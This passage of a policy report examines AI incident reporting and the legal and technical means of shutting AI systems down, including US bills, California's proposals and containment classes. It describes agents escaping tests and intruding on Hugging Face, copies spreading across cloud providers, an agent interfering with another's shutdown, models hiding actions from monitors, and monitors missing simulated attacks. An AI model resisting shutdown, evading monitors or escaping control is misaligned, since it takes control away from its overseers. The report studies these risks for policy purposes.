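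A report written on the first day may also describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, so a government office holding many such reports would be a target for theft. California and New York exempt the reports from their public-records laws, but they could still be stolen. It would be safer to leave the technical details out of the first report, since a duty officer needs to know that an agent has escaped before knowing exactly how. Secrecy may also leave other developers unaware that they have the same flaw. California's office will publish only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, starting in 2027, and New York's will do the same from 2028.

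The replies seem strong enough to justify a telephone call within hours and a written report some days later. But the call has to reach someone who can act on it. Under both state laws, a developer can meet the 24-hour reporting duty by telling a police force with jurisdiction, whose officers may not know whom in government to call.

### Employees, the public and inspectors

A reporting law does not help if the developer's managers decide that nothing reportable has happened, so SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. If an employee shows that such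 a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

This protection is narrow. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a problem is covered only by California's general whistleblower law. The new rules refer to employees, so they may not cover contractors, although a contractor ran some of the tests that went wrong in 2026. The law also sends employees to prosecutors, who are used to building cases over months. At the federal level, Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in a House committee since May 2025, and the committee has not held a session to amend it and vote on it.

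In both states, the public can use the same reporting channels as developers, so an organisation that caught an agent on its website, as Epoch AI did in October, could report it. But neither state's office is required to read reports from the public.

Governments can also look for incidents themselves. California requires large developers to send its emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries which company to worry about, but not that an incident had happened the night before. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute see incidents at once, but only in their own tests. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US nuclear regulator went further and stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant. An inspector stationed at OpenAI might have seen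 the alert of 27 June as soon as the staff on call did, but would have needed the skill and confidence to disagree with their advice.

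## Can a government lawfully order an AI system to be shut down?

If the company running an AI system refuses to switch it off, the duty officer needs the legal power to issue a binding shutdown order. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law providing for such orders, and California, home to several of the largest developers, had no power to issue them either. American officials would have had to rely on statutes written for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did in June.

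### The export controls of June 2026

Export controls limit who may receive sensitive goods and technology. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could get the model to find software weaknesses and show how to exploit them. The department restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later the same month.

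The US government can therefore already force a commercial model off the market, at least when the company can't separate its foreign users from its American ones. The government obtained a complete suspension without having to justify one. Congress has also exempted decisions under the main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from most of the judicial review that applies to other agencies' decisions.

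Export controls are much less useful against an AI system that is out of control, because they govern who receives a technology. An American company can keep running a controlled model on its own machines with American staff. Export controls would have been a poor basis for stopping OpenAI's tests in July.

### Other American statutes

A U.S. president needs legal authority to order a company to stop an activity. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because no statute allowed it. To shut down an AI system, a president would probably look to one of three older laws.

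The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and the transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Act could apply to a foreign group that steals a model and runs it on rented American computers, but it would be harder to apply when an American company's own agent escapes from a test. The Act also exempts the exchange of informational materials, and federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A company whose model produces text would surely make the same argument.

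The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to fill defence contracts before other orders. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. A government lawyer might argue that the power to allocate computing capacity includes the power to take it away from a dangerous model, but a court could well doubt that a law written to secure production and supplies allows officials to shut down a product.

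Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to authorizing a shutdown, though it applies to networks. During a war or threat of war, the president may close any facility for wire communication, and the government must compensate the owner. Officials might use this power to cut a data centre's connections, but the computers inside would keep running, and every other customer would lose service too. The owner would also have a good argument that an escaped AI agent is not a threat of war.

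Officials can also ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can be granted the same day. They would need an existing legal claim against the company, such as a breach of consumer or computer-crime law, and enough evidence to persuade the judge. If a company's AI agent was plainly breaking into other people's computers, this might be the quickest option.

### British and European powers

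British ministers have a broader power under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the country's security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption of energy supplies, communications or health services. The emergency must be happening or about to happen, the measure must be urgently necessary, and ordinary law must be too slow or too weak. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, and a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the monarch's formal approval would cause serious delay.

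If the copied model in the worked example had been running on machines in Britain, a minister could plausibly have used emergency regulations to order the cloud provider to disconnect it by Sunday night. The minister would have had to judge whether a copy that had harmed nobody threatened serious damage, and a court could later have disagreed. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or earlier if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months. The power would be of little use if the machines were abroad, for example in Virginia, and ministers did not use it even during COVID-19.

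The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Legally this is a "request", but a provider that ignores it risks the same fines as one that fails to report a serious incident.

The procedure is slow for an emergency. The Commission would usually have to study documents or test the model to justify such a step, and it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. It can shorten this period in urgent cases, but the Act sets no emergency timetable. In the hypothetical fast incident, copies of the model had reached 40 or more cloud providers within three days. The rules also generally exclude models that are still in development and not yet released, so they are poorly suited to accidents during testing.

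### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, would apply to an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down.

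The more contentious part is the emergency power. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A covered incident is any of the following, provided that it happens outside structured testing:

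- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least 100 million dollars in economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the measure as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but only one of the bill's four triggers requires any harm. In that respect the bill is much broader than California's reporting law, under which a loss of control usually counts only if somebody is hurt. In another respect it is narrower than the press release suggests, because the secretary could not issue an order until an incident had occurred, however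 alarming the warnings.

The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so the secretary might begin by telling a company to suspend a few accounts. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the company would carry out the order and that officials would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, keep the model's weights and operating records, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check that it had, by inspection if necessary.

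A company that objected would have 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in effect in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal, so the company might wait up to a week after the order for a decision. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and the bill doesn't require it to wait for the secretary's answer first. The bill denies an automatic pause only for the petition to the secretary, so the court could presumably still use its ordinary power to suspend an order while it hears a case.

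The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine would ruin a company with annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, within weeks. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could defy the order and still keep most of its revenue. The department could impose a fine only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For the biggest developers, the greater threat would be a lawsuit by the attorney general, which the bill also allows, because executives can be imprisoned for defying a judge.

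### Would it have covered the Hugging Face intrusion?

According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would not have applied because it excludes structured tests and unreleased models, but the text leaves both points somewhat open to dispute.

According to Roll Call, the agents ran on a combination of an OpenAI GPT model and an unreleased one. If the company was already selling the GPT model to others, the department could have treated at least the part of the swarm running on it as a covered system. But an order that stopped only some of the agents would have been of limited use.

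The testing exclusion is harder to get around. The bill defines red-teaming, the deliberate search for a system's flaws, as structured testing in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet, so everything they did at Hugging Face was outside the test. OpenAI's lawyer could answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", a phrase it does not define, and that the agents were still working on the benchmark. Both readings are arguable, and officials would want to work through them before an emergency.

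The secretary could address half of the problem without Congress, because the bill lets the department update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems. It could use that power to try to include unreleased models. But the bill does not let the department update the definition of a covered incident. The simplest fix would be for Congress to exclude a test from that definition only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

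Even without these gaps, an order or a prompt report could have helped only with the later containment, because the intrusion was over before OpenAI knew it was involved.

### Leaving the decision to companies or judges

A Senate bill with a similar nickname would give the government much less power. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study it. Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.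 His bill would help if a company wanted to stop its system in an emergency but otherwise couldn't, but it would not force an unwilling company to act.

Anthropic has lobbied for its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model's release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing a billion dollars in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack using AI, or a developer losing control of its model or agents. An independent evaluator, which the developer may pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release.

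The draft also provides that no other department, agency or officer in the country could order a company to stop releasing a model. This appears to rule out a shutdown power for states as well as for Homeland Security. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold and a single regulator that must go to court, since it lost two models for part of June under an order from a department that did not need a court's approval. That interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, because prior approval by a judge is a serious protection, and a company that has been subject to an order may know better than most how the power can be abused.

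Two other federal proposals are less definite. According to the summary in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties. This wording could cover a model that nobody outside the company has used. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

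### California's report

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. Two years later, after the summer's intrusions, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November.

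California's proposed power is structured differently from the federal ones. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order an immediate halt, even before an incident, if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Both that article and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) report that the state would step in only if the developer, given the first chance to contain the problem, failed or refused. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. California's emergency services office would then investigate and update its guidance.

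The order would stay in force while the developer appealed, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction, and a judge who found the evidence weak could suspend the order within days. The main difference from Anthropic's draft is therefore that in California the system would be off until a judge had looked at the case, while under Anthropic's draft the release could go ahead in the meantime.

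The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan adds that developers would have to work out shutdown procedures with their cloud providers for training runs, autonomous agents and public access, and that independent bodies would test these procedures periodically. This is one of the few proposals that deal with other companies' machines. An order under H.R. 9917 binds only the company whose system caused the incident, so it would not oblige a cloud provider to disconnect a copy that the developer no longer controls. That was the power missing in the worked example. The California report acknowledges that a model already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

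### The proposals compared

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | AI Emergency Button Act | Anthropic's draft | California's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred, such as resisting shutdown, hiding from monitors, pursuing an unintended goal, or causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | The company's own judgement | A risk of more than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of loss of human control, if the developer fails or refuses to act |
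| Who decides | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | The company | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
| Role of the courts | Review after the order | None reported | Approval before the order | Review after the order, which stands unless a court suspends it |
| Duration | No expiry date | Up to the company | None reported | Until the imminent danger has passed |
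| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day for defying an order | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Status in early December 2026 | In the House Homeland Security Committee | An objection blocked the fast route in September | A draft that Anthropic is lobbying for | Recommendations that need legislation |

The thresholds differ more than they seem to. Anthropic's draft sets its threshold at $1 billion, close to the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues say bounded loss of control begins, so it would leave companies to handle nearly all "deviations", the less severe category. H.R. 9917 would cover many of those deviations. It would allow an order if an agent hid a single command from a monitor during ordinary use, though hardly an order for a complete shutdown.

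### Are the triggers too vague?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, that it remains dangerously unclear "who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off, and when it's justified". H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who decides, and it lists what officials may order, from suspending an account to a full shutdown.

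The bill is weakest on when an order would be justified. Read literally, its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" covers a customer-service agent that learns to end calls quickly instead of solving problems, because the agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. AI systems routinely do this in small ways. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a system that gains access to its own weights or disobeys instructions concerning critical infrastructure, but it introduces them with "including", so they do not limit the definition. The proportionality requirement would therefore be almost the only safeguard against orders in trivial cases.

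Paul's objection in the Senate was also about breadth. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. H.R. 9917 would not require this, since few medical products meet its tests for computing cost and revenue. But a prescription tool built on a covered model would stop working if that model were shut down.

More precise triggers might not cover an emergency that lawmakers had not foreseen. A sensible compromise would be to keep a broad trigger for mild measures, such as suspending an account, and require a specific and serious danger before officials could switch off a whole system. H.R. 9917 partly reflects this approach. It directs the department to consider graduated measures when it writes its rules, but the decision to issue an order does not depend on them.

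### Could a government abuse the power?

A shutdown order would let a politician switch off the main product of a company he dislikes. This fear is reasonable, given that the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute with the company. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes a commentator who described that label as one reserved for firms controlled by foreign adversaries, such as Huawei. The commentator thought the message to every American company was "do business on our terms, or we will end your business".

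A developer's chief executive might criticise the president a month before an election, and the secretary might then find that the company's model has hidden an action from a monitor. The finding could even be true, since a model with millions of users will eventually do nearly everything. The president can dismiss at will all three officials involved under H.R. 9917. The company would be off the market until a court intervened, and it might lose customers permanently even if it won.

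Supporters can answer that the government already has blunt tools and has used them. Officials who want to hurt a developer can already use export controls, with less court oversight than they would face under H.R. 9917. A purpose-built law would at least require a stated incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. This argument would be stronger if H.R. 9917 replaced the existing tools instead of adding another. Anthropic's draft tries to make its procedure the only way to stop a release, but whether it would prevent a repeat of June depends on how the final wording treats export controls.

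Furedi's demand for evidence would be hard to enforce here, because an official who ordered a mistaken shutdown would probably never have to prove that the danger was real.

### Who loses the service?

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a shutdown would raise concerns about business continuity for companies that rely on a covered model. June's export controls illustrate the risk, since American users lost access along with everyone else even though the order did not concern them. TechTarget reports that companies are already asking AI vendors for contract terms that would let them shut down a system themselves.

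H.R. 9917 takes some account of these customers. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules, and it could require companies to have a backup system or an earlier version of the model ready. But an order from the secretary would only have to be proportionate to the incident. Congress could easily add a duty to weigh the harm to patients or passengers. In an emergency this might delay the order by an hour, which seems acceptable unless the system is spreading.

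The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. For example, a criminal or a foreign state could gain control of the switch and turn off a service that millions of people use. H.R. 9917 and Kennedy's bill both leave the switch in the company's hands, which avoids creating one central target in government, but each company's switch would still need protection.

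### Which safeguards would help?

Advocates of shutdown powers usually answer these objections by proposing judicial review, expiry dates and narrow thresholds. How well each safeguard works depends on what the government is trying to stop.

Anthropic's procedure works well when a company plans to release a model next month, because officials have time to persuade a judge first and the public loses little if the hearing takes two weeks. But it is poorly suited to a system that is already running. An evaluator could take up to 72 hours to report, and the department would then have to prepare its evidence, by which time an escaped agent might be far beyond its developer's reach. California's approach follows the same logic as a long-standing principle of American law, which lets officials act against urgent physical dangers before a hearing. In 1908, for example, the Supreme Court let Chicago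 seize and destroy rotten poultry without one because the owner could sue afterwards.

Court review after a shutdown is a weaker protection than it looks, since judges tend to defer to officials who claim to have secret evidence of a catastrophe. An expiry date on the order helps because it puts the burden on the government. Under a 72-hour limit, for example, the secretary could stop a system at once but would have to convince a judge within three days or let it restart. British emergency powers work similarly, with Parliament in place of the judge. The lack of such a limit is probably the most serious defect in H.R. 9917. California's promise to lift an order when the danger has passed offers some protection, but the officials who issued the order would presumably decide when it has passed.

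High thresholds protect companies from petty interference, but they also stop officials from acting early, when containment is easiest. An escaped model that has not yet done any damage may look harmless until it is too late to regain control. It would be more useful to set a high threshold for drastic or long-lasting orders and a lower one for a short pause. A developer could still lose a day's business to a false alarm, and people who think loss of control is practically impossible will not accept even that.

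### Prospects in Congress and California

Lieu said in November that Congress could pass H.R. 9917 before its term ends on 3 January. If it does not, he will have to reintroduce the bill, though in a friendlier House, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The roundup also reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. President Trump, who dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax in September, could still veto any such law.

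California may move sooner, since its legislators can introduce bills from 7 December and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with them on the recommendations. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but a shutdown power does not obviously fall under any of these. The bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar are negotiating would override state AI laws more generally, so a company that received a shutdown order from California might argue that only the federal government could issue one.

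## Would a shutdown order work, and what would it cost?

A shutdown order works only if its recipient controls the machines the AI system runs on. What the order could achieve, and whom it would harm, depends on where the system is. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping a system in one building or data centre "could be trivially easy". Stopping one everywhere might mean shutting down the internet.

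### A model on its developer's own machines

If a model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer's engineers can end its processes or, if that fails, cut the power. If the developer rents the machines, the cloud company may have to do this. The public would lose very little, because a model in training or testing has no customers. However, cutting the power to a shared data centre would also stop everyone else's work there.

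Finding everything that needs stopping can be harder than stopping it. In July, OpenAI took ten days to fully contain agents on its own computers. The company already wanted to stop them, so an order would not have made it much faster.

An order would make more difference to a reluctant company. Vermeer told USA Today that switching off a data centre exposes its operator to legal claims and angry customers, so an operator that is not liable for leaving the system running has little reason to act. In a paper described in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Oren Perez found that roughly 80 per cent of 1,213 AI incidents had no usable stop, and that in four out of five of those the missing element was legal, not technical. Perez's count supports the case for clear legal authority, although a stop might not have prevented the harm in every incident.

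Financial Express also reports an experiment on 17 models in which one AI agent interfered with another's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. The setting was artificial, and deployed systems may not do the same. Even so, a developer that automates shutdown would be wise to keep AI agents out of the mechanism. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

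### A model served to customers

The export controls of June 2026 tested this case in practice. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and covered even the company's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Within hours, the company's website showed one of the models as unavailable, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reported on 1 July that customers had the models back, so the suspension lasted at most 19 days.

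An order can take a commercial model off the market in an evening if the developer obeys. If several cloud companies serve the model, they may have to act too. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that large models run across many data centres, with backup systems that keep them going through an outage. The developer may not control all of this infrastructure.

A shutdown affects software that relies on the model as well as people using a chatbot. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check whether their internal tools, sales platforms and customer workflows called the suspended models, perhaps because their software had automatically switched to the newest one. British users lost access without warning, and Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that running the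 model in a British data centre would not have protected them, since the developer could still disconnect it.

June was a fairly mild test, however. The models were only days old, so few essential services can have depended on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Suspending a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would be much more disruptive. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, an executive at Illumio warns that workflows could stop overnight, and the head of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be the most exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models. Both companies sell security products, and neither executive offers measurements.

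A government could collect the missing facts itself. It would need to know which hospitals, banks and grid operators use which model, for what, and how long they could manage without it. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm whose agent signs up new clients. The firm might tolerate a stoppage for a few days but not for months, while a hospital laboratory might manage for only hours.

Suspending a model also doesn't always stop an agent that was using it. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that users can connect their agents to another company's model, including a foreign one. An order may therefore have to reach whoever operates the agent. Even then, instructions the agent has already sent can remain in force. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* explains that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already asked a bank to make.

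### An open-weight model that people have downloaded

Nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have copied. The developer can withdraw its own copy, websites can remove the download and cloud companies can refuse to run it, but everyone who has the model on a private machine would have to delete it voluntarily. An order to the developer alone would achieve almost nothing. Orders to the main download sites and cloud companies would slow the model's spread and keep it off the largest machines.

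Most of the services that stopped would belong to law-abiding users, including some who defend against attacks, as Hugging Face did with an open-weight model in July. An order meant to stop criminals from using the model might take it away from defenders while the criminals kept their copies.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that whoever issued the licences could cut off a dangerous system's computing power. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but they would need hardening against tampering, and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that all advanced chips included it. The licensing mechanism would not affect chips already in use without it. The issuer would also have power over every other use of the chips, which makes the worry about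 political abuse more serious.

### A system on machines nobody has identified

If a system has copied itself to unknown machines, officials have nobody to send a shutdown order to. Investigators must first find the copies. Cloud companies and network operators in several countries then have to disconnect them, and foreign governments may have to compel companies that refuse.

If officials can't find the copies of the AI system, they can only shut down whole groups of machines, such as every server in a cloud region, and hope the copies are among them. That would stop everything else running there, which might include payments, hospital records and the systems that schedule food deliveries. Officials would also have no easy way to tell whether the shutdown had worked.

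### Three classes of containment

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, the May 2026 framework, tries to match the severity of such measures to that of the incident. Its author, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, uses the narrow definition of loss of control and focuses on cases where regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. The framework sorts containment into three classes.

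| Class | What the incident justifies | Typical measures | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant restriction of infrastructure | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; at most, disrupting a single data centre | Mainly the operator and its customers |
| 1 | Significant restriction of infrastructure | Shutting down cloud regions; cutting parts of the network; recalling autonomous robots | Whole industries, through broken supply chains |
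| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Switching off power and industrial production | Possibly billions of people, through the loss of food, water and medical care |

Stopping a model on its developer's machines would fall into Class 0, while a system on unidentified machines could force a government into Class 1 or beyond. Gruetzemacher expects few cases in between, because a system that has spread past one data centre has probably spread to many. The cost of containment would therefore jump rather than rise gradually.

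He also separates accidents from cases where a system works against its operators. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, which act quickly and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. For a system that works against people, he wants officials to escalate in steps, with a higher authority approving each one, and to keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone. Class 2 measures need approval at the highest political level and are generally unsuitable for automation, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

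Gruetzemacher's rule for moving up a class is that the threshold should roughly equal the damage the containment would do. In one passage, he appears to measure that threshold by the damage society has already suffered. If so, officials facing a $50 billion network shutdown would wait until the AI system had done $50 billion in harm, then cause as much again by ordering the shutdown. It would make more sense to compare the damage from containment with the future harm it would prevent, which is closer to what he says about Class 2.

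Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear and that a usable version needs significant further work. He does not cover how officials would detect and confirm an incident, which they would have to do before choosing a class.

### RAND's study of global options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways the United States might act alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened humanity.

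The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings provide substantial shielding and no one can test the effect without setting off the explosions. The pulse could wreck the power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

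Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would still disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. It would also be hard to do. Many companies, most of them probably outside the United States, control the routes that traffic takes. The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses looks easier to shut down, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in US territory, but most lookups would keep working for about a day using copies on other computers. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Any of these measures would at best contain the AI system, and responders would have to coordinate the rest of the response without the internet.

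The remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue system. One kind of program would occupy the computing capacity the system needs, and another would find the system and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. A program able to defeat the rogue system might need as much independence as its target, and people could lose control of it too.

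He concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention more important, and that governments should agree on coordinated measures before a crisis. Gruetzemacher builds on this work and was one of its peer reviewers, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

The study doesn't show that every shutdown would fail. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and calls the options he excluded "likely critical elements" of an overall strategy. He thinks a local power cut would probably be better than a nuclear electromagnetic pulse if officials can identify the machines.

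### Does a partial shutdown buy time?

Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, says in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today". He compares it to shutting down the internet globally, and Vermeer's study suggests the comparison is fair. But Rebholz still recommends that organisations control their own agents and keep other people's out, so his objection does not extend to local shutdowns.

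A partial shutdown can be useful even if some copies survive. In the fast incident, copies of a model had reached six cloud providers by Wednesday morning. Suppose the number of providers hosting copies doubles every day, which is an invented rate. If officials disconnect four of the six, the copies will take about 38 hours to spread from the remaining two to six again. In that time hospitals could switch to paper records, and foreign governments could persuade the other two providers to act. If the copies spread more slowly, the shutdown would gain more time.

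A shutdown order helps only if the government knows where at least some copies of the AI system are and has people ready to use the extra hours. If nobody warns hospitals or contacts foreign governments in that time, the shutdown only postpones the problem.

Companies are also building finer controls. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. MuleSoft claims that these orders hold even if an agent tries to evade them. A cybersecurity executive quoted by IT Brew suggests giving agents access credentials that expire unless someone renews them. Such controls make a partial stop less disruptive, but only for agents whose owners have installed them.

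### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of delay

Vermeer told USA Today that whoever uses a kill switch will want to act quickly but also be fairly sure that using it is necessary. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these aims conflict.

Officials might receive an alarm suggesting that a widely used model is driving a spreading attack. They can suspend the model now, or wait a day for investigators and suspend it then if the alarm is real. They put the chance that it is real at 10 per cent. Suspending the model for a day over a false alarm would cost 200 million dollars. If the alarm is real, waiting a day would allow a billion dollars of preventable damage. Officials would suspend the model either way if the alarm is real, so the comparison leaves out the cost of that suspension.

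Stopping now has an expected cost of 0.9 × $200 million, or $180 million. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × $1 billion, or $100 million. Officials might also order a partial stop, such as by suspending the most suspicious accounts. If this cost $10 million whether or not the alarm was real, and prevented half the damage, its expected cost would be $10 million + 0.1 × $500 million, or $60 million.

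| Invented assumptions | Stop now ($ million) | Partial stop ($ million) | Wait a day ($ million) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 180 | 60 | 100 | Partial stop |
| Chance of a real alarm is 20 per cent | 160 | 110 | 200 | Partial stop |
| Needless suspension costs $100 million | 90 | 60 | 100 | Partial stop |
| Delay does $10 billion of damage | 180 | 510 | 1,000 | Stop now |
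| Delay does $100 million of damage | 180 | 15 | 10 | Wait |

The result depends heavily on how much damage a delay would do. A tenfold change in the probability would matter just as much, but investigators can often narrow the probability within hours by checking records, as the developer's engineer did in the invented hospital incident. Officials cannot observe the damage from delay before it happens, so they have to infer it, mainly from whether the system can spread in the meantime. Waiting a day may do little harm if an agent is confined to its developer's machines, but it may make a shutdown impossible if the system is copying itself.

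The method also becomes unreliable when the imagined damage is large enough. An official who feared a trillion dollars of damage would prefer a full stop to waiting even if the alarm had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being real. Furedi objected to this kind of reasoning. A short or partial stop limits the harm from acting on a false alarm, because officials can reverse it the next day when the evidence is better.

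Missing a real attack is also harmful. Axios reports that in ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. A developer could make its monitors more sensitive, but they would probably then raise more false alarms. If each alarm had a 10 per cent chance of being real, nine in ten would already be false, and after the third or fourth needless shutdown, companies might start looking for reasons not to obey the orders.

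### Making a shutdown bearable

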